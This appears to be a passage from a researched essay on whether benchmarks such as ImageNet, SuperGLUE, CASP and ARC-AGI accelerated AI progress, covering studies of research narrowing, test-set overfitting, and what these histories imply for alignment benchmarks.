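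Eleven teams entered the contest in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. The older methods didn't improve much between 2011 and 2012. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8% and the 2012 runner-up 26.2%, though the organisers had changed some of the categories in between. AlexNet was the only deep network entered in 2012, and it made over a third fewer errors than the runner-up. The next year 24 teams entered, the vast majority using deep networks, and in 2014 there were 36.

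In 2012 the contest gave a neglected method a public win that other researchers could not easily explain away, and from 2013 to 2017 it let many teams refine that method. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that researchers often tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, because each experiment took little computing. They then scaled up the promising designs to ImageNet. This is hill-climbing as the mechanism premise describes it, and the steady fall in error after 2012 is the best evidence for the premise in any of the four fields.

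Much of what made AlexNet work came from outside the contest. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, date from the 1980s. AlexNet's makers trained its 60 million parameters with an efficient GPU program and a new technique called dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. GPUs alone were not enough, since a University of Amsterdam team had already used one to train the classifier in its 2011 localisation entry. The other ingredient, ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, did come from the benchmark's makers.

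An older competition, PASCAL VOC, helps separate the effect of ImageNet's data from that of its contest. PASCAL VOC began in 2005 and, like ImageNet later, had an annual contest, a public dataset and standard scoring. In 2010 it had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images. It became an established benchmark but did not lead researchers to turn to deep learning. A network as large as AlexNet would probably have memorised such a small training set and done badly on new images. A poor result in a respected contest might then have confirmed researchers' low opinion of neural networks.

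ResNet supports the proponents' claim that methods from ImageNet carried over to other problems. Its main idea was to let information skip past layers, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. IBM used a residual network in its 2017 speech system, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one a year later to predict protein structures. Later tests on new images have supported ImageNet's ranking of models, but not their exact scores.

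### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Systems matched human scores on language benchmarks even faster. OpenAI's first GPT model led GLUE with an average score of 72.8 when it appeared in June 2018. Google's BERT reached 80.5 that October, and by July 2019 the best system had 88.4, against an estimated 87.1 for people. SuperGLUE was released in May 2019, and systems passed its human baseline about twenty months later.

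| Date | System | SuperGLUE score | What it first learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 | Fill in hidden words |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 | The same, with more text and longer training |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | Restore missing stretches of text |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 89.9 | Fill in hidden words |
| | Human estimate | 89.8 | |

The last column matters for the causal question. Developers first pretrained each of these systems on a huge collection of ordinary text, such as books and web pages, by having it predict words they had hidden. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it briefly on SuperGLUE's own labelled examples. Three of the eight tasks had fewer than 600 of these examples, whereas T5 learned from about 750 gigabytes of web text in pretraining. SuperGLUE was part of the training objective during fine-tuning, but most of what the systems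 knew about English came from pretraining.

GPT-3 did fairly well on SuperGLUE without being fine-tuned for it. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word of a text, and reported in 2020 that it scored 71.8 when its prompt included 32 worked examples of each task. That was well below T5 but slightly above the fine-tuned BERT with which the leaderboard had opened a year earlier.

Researchers used GLUE and SuperGLUE mainly to choose between methods. The T5 paper compared dozens of variations in architecture, training objective and data, and judged them partly by their scores on these two tests. Without a common scale, it would have been much harder to tell which changes were worth keeping. The benchmarks also made it obvious across the field that pretraining worked. But the transformer architecture came from research on translation, and SuperGLUE contributed nothing to the supply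 of text or computing power.

Hardt makes a related point in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Predicting the next word freed developers from the need for human labels, since any text already contains the right answers. Researchers then found that the prediction error falls in a regular way as models, data and computing power grow together, so developers could use it to decide whether to build a larger model. The prediction error, rather than a benchmark such as SuperGLUE, gave them the clear target that the mechanism premise requires. Anyone who expects alignment to follow the same path should be able to name its equivalents of both text prediction and SuperGLUE.

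In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of machine learning researchers' opinions, Zachary Lipton observed that a single language benchmark used to attract hundreds of models, whereas developers now test each new general-purpose model on hundreds of benchmarks. Any one score is therefore less likely to be the reason developers built the model.

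### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested such predictions every two years since 1994. John Moult and other founders wanted a fair test because groups had usually checked their methods on structures that were already public, which made claims of success hard to trust.

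The organisers obtain sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. The main score, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and find what percentage of amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). GDT is the average of the four percentages:

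$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

A prediction with 40% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 70. Moult regards a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results.

From 2006 to 2016 the best team's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, stayed around 40 or lower. In 2018 DeepMind entered for the first time, with AlphaFold, and scored just under 60. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all the proteins in the test. In their 2021 paper on the system, Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

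CASP gave researchers a trusted measure and made it easy for a newcomer to show that its method worked. DeepMind had no long record in structural biology, yet biologists accepted its result quickly because the test was blind, and nobody could have tuned a method to structures that were not yet public.

Most of what AlphaFold 2 learned from came from the Protein Data Bank rather than from CASP. Biologists had been filling this public archive since 1971, and it held about 170,000 structures. Databases of related protein sequences also helped, because two amino acids that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. Neural network designs came from work on images and language, and DeepMind had the engineers and specialised processors to train a large model.

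In protein structure, unlike in language, the training target was almost the same as the contest score, which bears on the mechanism premise. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly to reduce the error in predicted atom positions, which is close to what CASP measures. This was possible because thousands of laboratories had already worked out correct structures, at great expense and for other reasons. CASP's first two decades show that a good metric could do little before methods could make full use of those structures.

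### ARC-AGI

A test can be clear, public and easy to score without producing much progress. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them manageable, and a computer can check an answer instantly. Chollet designed each puzzle to need an unfamiliar rule, so that memorising examples would help little.

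The best entry in a public contest in 2020 solved about 21% of ARC's hidden puzzles. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell, another contributor to the 2023 collection by Goldblum and colleagues, said that no AI system came close to people on ARC. In 2024 the record was about 33% before the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million and drew over 1,400 teams. The contest raised the record to 55.5%. Many of the strongest entries adapted language models that others had already trained.

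The largest jump came from outside the contest in December 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's o3, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. It scored 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. A year earlier, no general model could do anything similar. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

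The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with small game-like environments that a system must learn to play without instructions. Humans solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 0.50% among leading models. By September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reported a score of 62.7% for that model on the foundation's Standard harness, the software through which every model plays the games. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of a long session.

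These results suggest that general improvements in AI mattered more than the puzzles. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, policy and industry and found that a benchmark's existence can be enough to make an area of research grow. ARC-AGI-1 did attract people and money, but for about five years they had no method that worked well on it. More computing power did not help much until somebody found a way to use it.

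ARC was not completely separate from training, however. The version of o3 that OpenAI submitted had been trained on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. Laboratories also publicise their ARC scores, so they have reason to work on whatever raises them. Such work may explain part of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, but outsiders can't tell how much.

ARC also qualifies Wei's claim that AI will solve every problem that is solvable and easy to verify. The claim held for ARC-AGI-1, but it included no timeline. In a field such as alignment, where people hope to solve a problem before some deadline, a five-year wait for a suitable method could matter a great deal.

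### If the benchmarks had not existed

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher who also contributed to the 2023 collection, thinks ImageNet and other academic benchmarks catalysed the deep learning revolution. Without them, he says, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might still not have accepted it. Neural networks carried a stigma, and it took striking results on a test that everyone understood to change people's minds.

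*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning model in the contest in 2010 or 2011, and that nearly all the entries were deep learning models by 2014. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have also said that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. The contest vindicated them, so their account is not neutral, but the entry lists are consistent with it.

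There is a good case that the absence of ImageNet would have delayed computer vision by only a year or two. Deep networks were already cutting error rates in speech recognition before AlexNet won. In 2011 a Swiss team trained one on GPUs and won a contest for recognising traffic signs, with fewer errors than the human volunteers. GPUs were becoming cheaper and labelled images more plentiful. Hinton's group had worked on neural networks for decades without a prize, and would presumably have found another way to show that they worked.

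But those earlier successes also came on shared tests. Speech researchers could tell that neural networks were better because they tested on the same recordings and used the same measure of error, and the Swiss team won a public contest. So the evidence against ImageNet's importance is partly evidence that benchmarks in general matter. Without shared tests, commercial products might have persuaded sceptics, since users notice when dictation software improves. But companies have reasons to keep their methods secret, and a better product doesn't show which part of it made the difference.

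Language models are harder to fit into Wilson's argument. Without GLUE or SuperGLUE, researchers would still have had a measure of how well a model predicts text, and they could have seen that larger models wrote better. They would have had more trouble comparing one laboratory's methods with another's. The rest of the field might have taken longer to adopt pretraining, but it probably would still have done so.

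Protein folding is an intermediate case. DeepMind could have trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank without CASP and tested it on newly published structures. But CASP had kept attention on the problem for over twenty years and had shown how far earlier methods fell short. DeepMind chose a problem that already had a well-known score and a date for the next test. We can't tell from the published scores whether it would have made the same choice without CASP, because that depends on the motives of a few people.

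Wilson himself doubts that the old benchmarks are still as useful as they were. By 2023, he thought, gains on standard benchmarks came more from engineering details and computing power than from new ideas, and he wanted new benchmarks to replace the old ones.

### How far the histories support the premises

The four cases are good evidence that benchmarks change what researchers believe and work on. The change in computer vision was fast and followed one result, and the people involved give the same explanation. Speech recognition allows a rough comparison within a single field, because DARPA funded research on much the same problem twice, first without common data and then with it. The second program lasted longer and made steadier progress. It also had better computers and methods that researchers had spent ten years improving, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came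 from the shared test.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how much benchmarks sped up progress. A falling error rate doesn't show how many years a benchmark saved, and there is no second version of each field, with the same data and computing power but no common score, to compare against. Supporters of the historical premise also chose these fields because they succeeded, which makes benchmarks look more reliable than they are. If ARC had been retired in 2023, or CASP in 2016, people might now cite them as respected tests that led to little progress.

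The cases only partly support the mechanism premise. Image recognition fits it well, because teams trained on the labelled photographs and tried to improve the contest score. Protein structure fits too, but only because experimenters had already determined so many structures. In language, most of the computing power went into training models to predict text, and people used the benchmarks to decide which of those models to keep. The premise's "clear target" could therefore mean a training objective, a way to choose between finished systems, or a score that persuades outsiders. Alignment researchers might obtain one of these without the others.

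As in Sutton's examples, people in all four fields already agreed on what a right answer was. No benchmark in these histories created such agreement where it was missing, so the histories offer no direct evidence for the measurability premise.

Better evidence on the historical premise would require comparing many areas of research, including those with no famous success, and examining records of what researchers did before and after they adopted a benchmark. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson have addressed the question for the field as a whole.

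## What studies of the research literature show about benchmarks

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks made AI research fast and narrow. They interviewed 45 people, including the government officials who introduced benchmarks and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple, and read archives going back to the 1950s. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords linked to five approaches to AI, then estimated how quickly new papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed.

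### How research converged on deep learning

Before 2012 the popular methods changed every few years. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning people can inspect, gave way in the mid-1990s to support vector machines, which have mathematical guarantees about their errors. In 2013 the number of papers on deep learning began to rise steeply, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson point out that the other methods' share of papers therefore shrank, because the field was growing exponentially.

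They attribute this partly to career incentives. If conferences expect a record score, the safest project is to slightly improve the system that holds the record. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guaranteed some gain, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. The mechanism premise also implies this effect, since a clear target steers researchers away from other work.

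Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, however, because AI researchers had used them since 1987 without settling on one method. Koch and Peterson give two reasons for this. Reviewers and theorists still cared about things other than accuracy. Many papers, for example, plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Computers were also too slow, and data too scarce, for any method to do much better than the rest. GPUs and large datasets later helped neural networks much more than other methods, and the companies that owned the data began to outspend governments. In 2022 the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

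A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large neural networks were unusually good at. Because those networks were also hard to understand, reviewers had little except the score to judge them by, which made the score even more important. This account is more convincing than one in which benchmarks came first and deep learning followed, but it makes the separate contribution of benchmarks harder to isolate.

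The choice of conferences also affects the counts. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, in 2013. ICLR isn't among the 14 conferences that Koch and Peterson searched, so they probably understate the growth of deep learning. They may also understate work on older methods, if the researchers who continued it moved to statistics journals.

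### Fewer datasets, many of them borrowed

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) had already measured a different kind of narrowing in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use, to study 133 tasks such as facial recognition and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative).

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If researchers on a task use $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times they use dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then the version corrected for small samples is

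$$G_s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and 1 when they use only one. Suppose researchers use a task's four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences between all pairs, counting each pair twice, add up to 360. They would add up to 600 if all 100 uses went to one dataset, so the coefficient is 360/600, or 0.60.

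That is the median for real tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the invented task, a rise of that size would increase the leading dataset's share of uses from about 62 percent to 70 percent. The trend is real but moderate, and research was already concentrated when their data begin.

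Researchers often relied on datasets that somebody had built for a different task. The table gives the figures for the median task.

| Area | Share of use that goes to datasets from other tasks | Share of datasets built for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In a typical task, most of the datasets were created for that task, but most of the usage is of datasets created for other tasks. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested their systems on a dataset designed for generating images. Koch said in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that researchers who know of a more suitable dataset may still need to use a famous one for their paper to be seen as legitimate. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, created the datasets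 that account for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample.

Koch and colleagues think some concentration is healthy, because a community has to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good. Koch also said in the interview that they had measured the risk of distorted progress but had not shown that any distortion took place.

These figures are weak evidence on whether concentration speeds up research. Koch and colleagues had data on 133 tasks but did not examine whether scores rose faster on the more concentrated ones. Language research offers a hint that they might not have. Concentration grew more slowly there than elsewhere, and in some versions of the analysis the trend reversed. Yet language systems improved as quickly as any in AI during those years, the period of BERT, T5 and GPT-3.

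### Disagreement among the people who were there

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports on roughly hour-long interviews with 26 language researchers about how the field had changed. The older researchers remembered a small community where everybody knew each other, DARPA's grants came without deliverables, and people judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done such a thing before. Many interviewees said that this changed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and that DARPA later began to demand measurable results every year.

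The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the move to benchmarks was good. Some regretted that funders lost patience with ideas that didn't score well at once, citing the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and freed the field from techniques that researchers admired for their elegance but that performed badly. When interviewed, many still thought benchmarks necessary, and nearly all thought them increasingly insufficient. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls the success of benchmarks undeniable but the scientific case for them far less clear than the case against.

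Researchers also argued in the interviews that when a field narrows to one method, it later spreads out again. They described a cycle in which a breakthrough sets off a wave of papers applying the new method to everything. When the easy gains run out, people turn to the method's flaws, and some of that work leads to the next breakthrough.

Several of the researchers felt that the current cycle had changed the field more than earlier ones by concentrating it on fewer methods, which worried some of them. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, told Koch and Peterson that new directions would come once scaling stalled, but that spending a few billion dollars more could always bring some further improvement. Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021 and the interviews in 2023, too early to show whether the field will diversify again.

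Koch and Peterson say it is "unanswerable" whether this concentration produces better or worse knowledge than open-ended research. They also give what may be the best defence of the concentration, that researchers came closer to AI's original goal of general intelligence by working on narrow commercial tasks than by theorising about the mind.

### Ideas that score badly at first

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attack on the historical premise. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means that a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. They argue that ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps them alive until then. In their view, benchmarks make that harder because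 an idea with no immediate gain to show struggles to win publication, funding and students, an effect they call the exaptation tax.

Their examples come from the history of the methods that now dominate AI:

- The long short-term memory network, a design for processing sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997. It attracted few citations for about a decade, while support vector machines led the benchmarks, and later ran the voice assistants on people's phones.
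- Researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but statistical systems went on winning until computers, data and training methods caught up.
- The procedure for training neural networks, backpropagation, has its mathematical core in a Finnish master's thesis of 1970 on rounding errors, which never mentions neural networks.

They use this to answer people who credit benchmarks with AlphaFold and modern language models, arguing that benchmark-driven selection "has harvested more than it has planted". Benchmarks selected neural networks in 2012, but neural networks were there to be selected only because a few people had kept working on them while most of the field lost interest.

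The examples show that a poor score can be a bad guide to an idea's future, but they are weaker evidence that benchmarks held the ideas back. Neural translation scored poorly for years because the computers of the time could not make it work well, so its low scores were accurate. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually showed its worth. Another of their cases, the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks improve by competing with each other, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

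Their list also includes only ideas that survived, so it can't show how many others were abandoned. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers, which found that the range of topics had stopped widening. The conservation comparison is a fair reason to keep some variety in research, but it doesn't show how much is worthwhile.

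### What counts and interviews cannot settle about cause

Benchmarks, fast GPUs, huge datasets and corporate money coincided in the early 2010s, and each would have pushed researchers towards deep learning. Gururaja and colleagues also point to standard software, which made some methods much easier to try than others, and to the growth of the field. The number of people publishing at the main language conferences rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. A community of that size needs an impersonal way to compare results, so growth may have produced both the benchmarks and the crowding.

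Counting papers shows what people wrote about and when, but not why. People can give their reasons in interviews, but they are recalling them decades later, knowing how things turned out. Koch and Peterson interviewed the officials who set up the benchmarks, who have a stake in their success. Gururaja and colleagues found some of their participants through other participants' recommendations, and all of them were language researchers. One participant described linguists who had left the field because the focus on machine learning alienated them. People like that are the most likely to think the field lost something, and a study of current researchers mostly leaves them out.

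A stronger test would compare tasks that acquired a benchmark with similar tasks that never had one, but tasks without a benchmark usually have no agreed measure of progress.

### What the same narrowing would do to alignment

For alignment, the worry is that a popular benchmark would pull researchers away from conceptual work, such as working out what it means for a model to be honest, which gives them no record score to report. Duan wanted benchmarks partly because they would give researchers a career reason to work on safety, but Koch and Peterson blame that same incentive for narrowing research. Alignment is a small field, so a few dozen people changing direction could leave a question with nobody working on it.

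Proponents can reply that the field had to narrow to progress quickly, and that a small field gains more from focus than a large one does. The early history of AI supports them. From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers had plenty of theories and no accepted way to choose between them. DARPA program managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked. The field split into rival camps, and Koch and Peterson think its lack of proper evaluation helped cause the collapse in funding. Without shared tests, alignment research could also split into camps and lose funding.

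How much a field gains from focus depends on whether researchers converge on the right thing. Lotfi and colleagues cite a formal model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists who share results widely agree sooner, but those with fewer links are more likely to reach the correct answer. The speech researchers of the late 1980s converged quickly and turned out to be right. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody has yet established that progress on alignment benchmarks goes with progress on the real problem.

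They add that protecting unfashionable work would only waste some effort if they are wrong, whereas the field may be discarding what it most needs if they are right. This asymmetry is less obvious for safety than for science in general. If powerful AI systems arrive within a few years, effort spent on ideas that need two decades to mature could be a serious loss, and slow progress on well-defined problems would itself be dangerous.

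Convergence can also produce a solution that nobody understands. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but Koch and Peterson note that biologists are no closer to knowing how proteins fold. Biologists can still use the predictions, because they can check a predicted shape by experiment. A training method that makes a model score well on honesty for unknown reasons is harder to trust, because it may be impossible to check the model's honesty in the situations that matter most.

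Building more benchmarks would not necessarily spread research across more of them. Koch and colleagues found that research communities kept making new datasets but continued to use the famous ones, so most safety researchers might still work on only a handful of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed. Lotfi and colleagues instead suggest changing what conferences reward. A conference could rank papers separately by benchmark results and by novelty, and accept the best from both lists.

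The two decades before 2012 are the closest thing to a precedent for using benchmarks without narrowing research. Slow computers and scarce data helped prevent narrowing then, but they won't now, because anyone who publishes an alignment score can expect others to optimize for it with a great deal of compute. The only safeguard from that period still available to alignment researchers is reviewers who care about more than the score.

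## Whether benchmark gains survive a fresh test

When a whole field works on a few public benchmarks, researchers test thousands of systems on the same questions, and statistical theory suggests that the scores should then become unreliable. If that had happened to ImageNet, much of the progress of the 2010s would have been illusory, and alignment researchers would have little reason to copy the benchmark approach. Several teams have checked by building new tests and running the old methods on them.

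### Why reusing a test ought to spoil it

A test score is trustworthy when the test questions have had no influence on the system. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a team breaks this condition as soon as it changes its model because of an earlier score. This can happen even if nobody on the team sees an answer, because some of the changes they keep for raising the score help only on those questions.

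Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out how much difference this makes. Suppose first that researchers fix $k$ models before anyone looks at the test, which has $n$ examples drawn independently from one population. Let $R_S(f)$ be a model's error on the test and $R_D(f)$ its true error. Then

$$\Pr\{\text{some model has } |R_S(f) - R_D(f)| > \varepsilon\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

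Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of $n$ independent results strays far from its expected value, and adding up that chance over all the models gives the factor $k$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of error one is willing to accept, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The ImageNet validation set, on which most researchers tested their models, has $n = 50{,}000$ images. With $k = 1{,}000$ models and $\delta = 0.05$, $2k/\delta$ is 40,000, its natural logarithm is about 10.6, and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.010. So with 95% confidence, all thousand scores are within about one percentage point of their true values. Testing a million models would widen the margin only to about 1.3 points, because $k$ appears inside a logarithm.

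This guarantee no longer holds when researchers choose each model after seeing the earlier scores. In the worst case, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For the same numbers that is $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 14 percentage points, though the actual error could differ from this by a constant factor.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces errors of this order without any knowledge of the task. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits $k$ random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote of the remaining lists. Each remaining list agrees with the true answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined list does well on the leaderboard but would do no better than chance on other questions. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists would give a false gain of about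 3 points on a test of 50,000 questions, and 10,000 lists would give about 10.

Real researchers are not attackers, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a score can still be valid when there is some dependence between models and test data. But this dependence can greatly widen the margin of error that theory guarantees. How close the actual error comes to that margin is an empirical question.

### The Ladder

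Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, guards against overfitting by splitting the test set in two. Competitors see their scores on one part during the contest, and Kaggle ranks them on the other part at the end. This protects the final ranking, but competitors can still overfit to the scores they see. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit, as the makers of SuperGLUE do.

Blum and Hardt proposed a rule for the public leaderboard called the Ladder. It shows a competitor a new score only if that score beats their previous best by some fixed step. Otherwise it shows the old best again. Suppose the step is half a point and a team's best accuracy is 90.0%. If the next submission scores 90.3%, the team still sees 90.0%. If the one after that scores 90.7%, the team sees 90.5%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the step.

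The rule works because competitors cannot build on small fluctuations that they never see. With a step of half a point, accuracy can rise at most 200 times between 0 and 100%, so even an unlimited number of submissions reveals little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best score on the board is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 50,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, this comes to about 7 points, again up to a constant, and it hardly changes as submissions accumulate, whereas $\sqrt{k/n}$ reaches 100 points once there are as many submissions as examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later showed that adding randomness to the rule makes the error shrink faster as the test grows, at the rate $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$.

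Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard of 4,000 hidden answers. The false gain grew quickly with the number of submissions under Kaggle's rules but stayed small under the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, and the two methods gave nearly the same ranking because the competitors had done little overfitting. Researchers later compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

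Blum and Hardt suggest as an explanation that people may be following the Ladder without knowing it, by acting only when a new model clearly beats the previous best. This is plausible for academics who compare a handful of designs by hand. It is less reassuring for automated searches, because AI agents that run thousands of experiments against one score might exploit much smaller differences.

### Telling a gain from noise

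Even without any overfitting, a small improvement may be luck. For a system that gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy on 2,000 questions, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 2000}$, or about 0.7 points. If a second system scores 91% and the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.9 points, barely less than the one-point gain.

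A paired comparison, which looks at how the two systems did on each question, can detect much smaller differences. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. Suppose the systems disagree on 60 of the 2,000 questions, with the second right on 40 and the first on 20. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. If they disagreed on about 340 questions, as they would if their mistakes were unrelated, the same one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

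Competing systems often make the same mistakes, so paired tests usually make it easier to tell them apart. But when Blum and Hardt used paired tests on the top ten entries in the photograph contest, only the eighth and ninth differed reliably from the first.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the steps used to make the originals. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, in roughly the same period as the original images. Crowd workers checked the photographs under the original instructions, and the team selected 10,000 of them. Nobody could have used the new images for tuning. The team then ran them through models from a decade of research. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the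 model's first guess is right.

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

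Every model did worse. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. The few shifts near the top involve models whose scores were within a point of each other, where noise alone could reorder them. A straight line describes the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2.$$

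Recht and colleagues found evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop, even though the drop is close to the 14 points in the worst-case calculation. They compared older and newer models. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so overfitting should have made their gains on the old test shrink on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, which researchers had used even more heavily, each point corresponded to about 1.7.

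The new images were probably just harder. To check, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, varying how often crowd workers had selected each image as an example of its class.

| How often workers picked the images, on average | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

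All three versions contained only correctly labelled photographs, but average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks the team tested, excluding AlexNet and a few designed to match it. A figure such as "83% on ImageNet" therefore depends heavily on which photographs the makers kept.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out every kind of overfitting. If reusing the test had inflated all scores by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would have barely changed. To detect that, they would have needed images that the original makers had collected at the same time and kept hidden for years, and they knew of none.

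### Why a harder test can keep the same order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores could fall while rankings hold. Each model $j$ has a single level of skill, $s_j$, and each image has a level of difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two models with skills of 1.5 and 1.2, and let $\sigma$ be 1. On an easy test with $\mu = 0$ they score about 86% and 80%. On a harder one with $\mu = 0.5$ they score 76% and 69%. Both scores fall, the better model stays ahead, and its lead grows slightly, as it did on the rebuilt tests.

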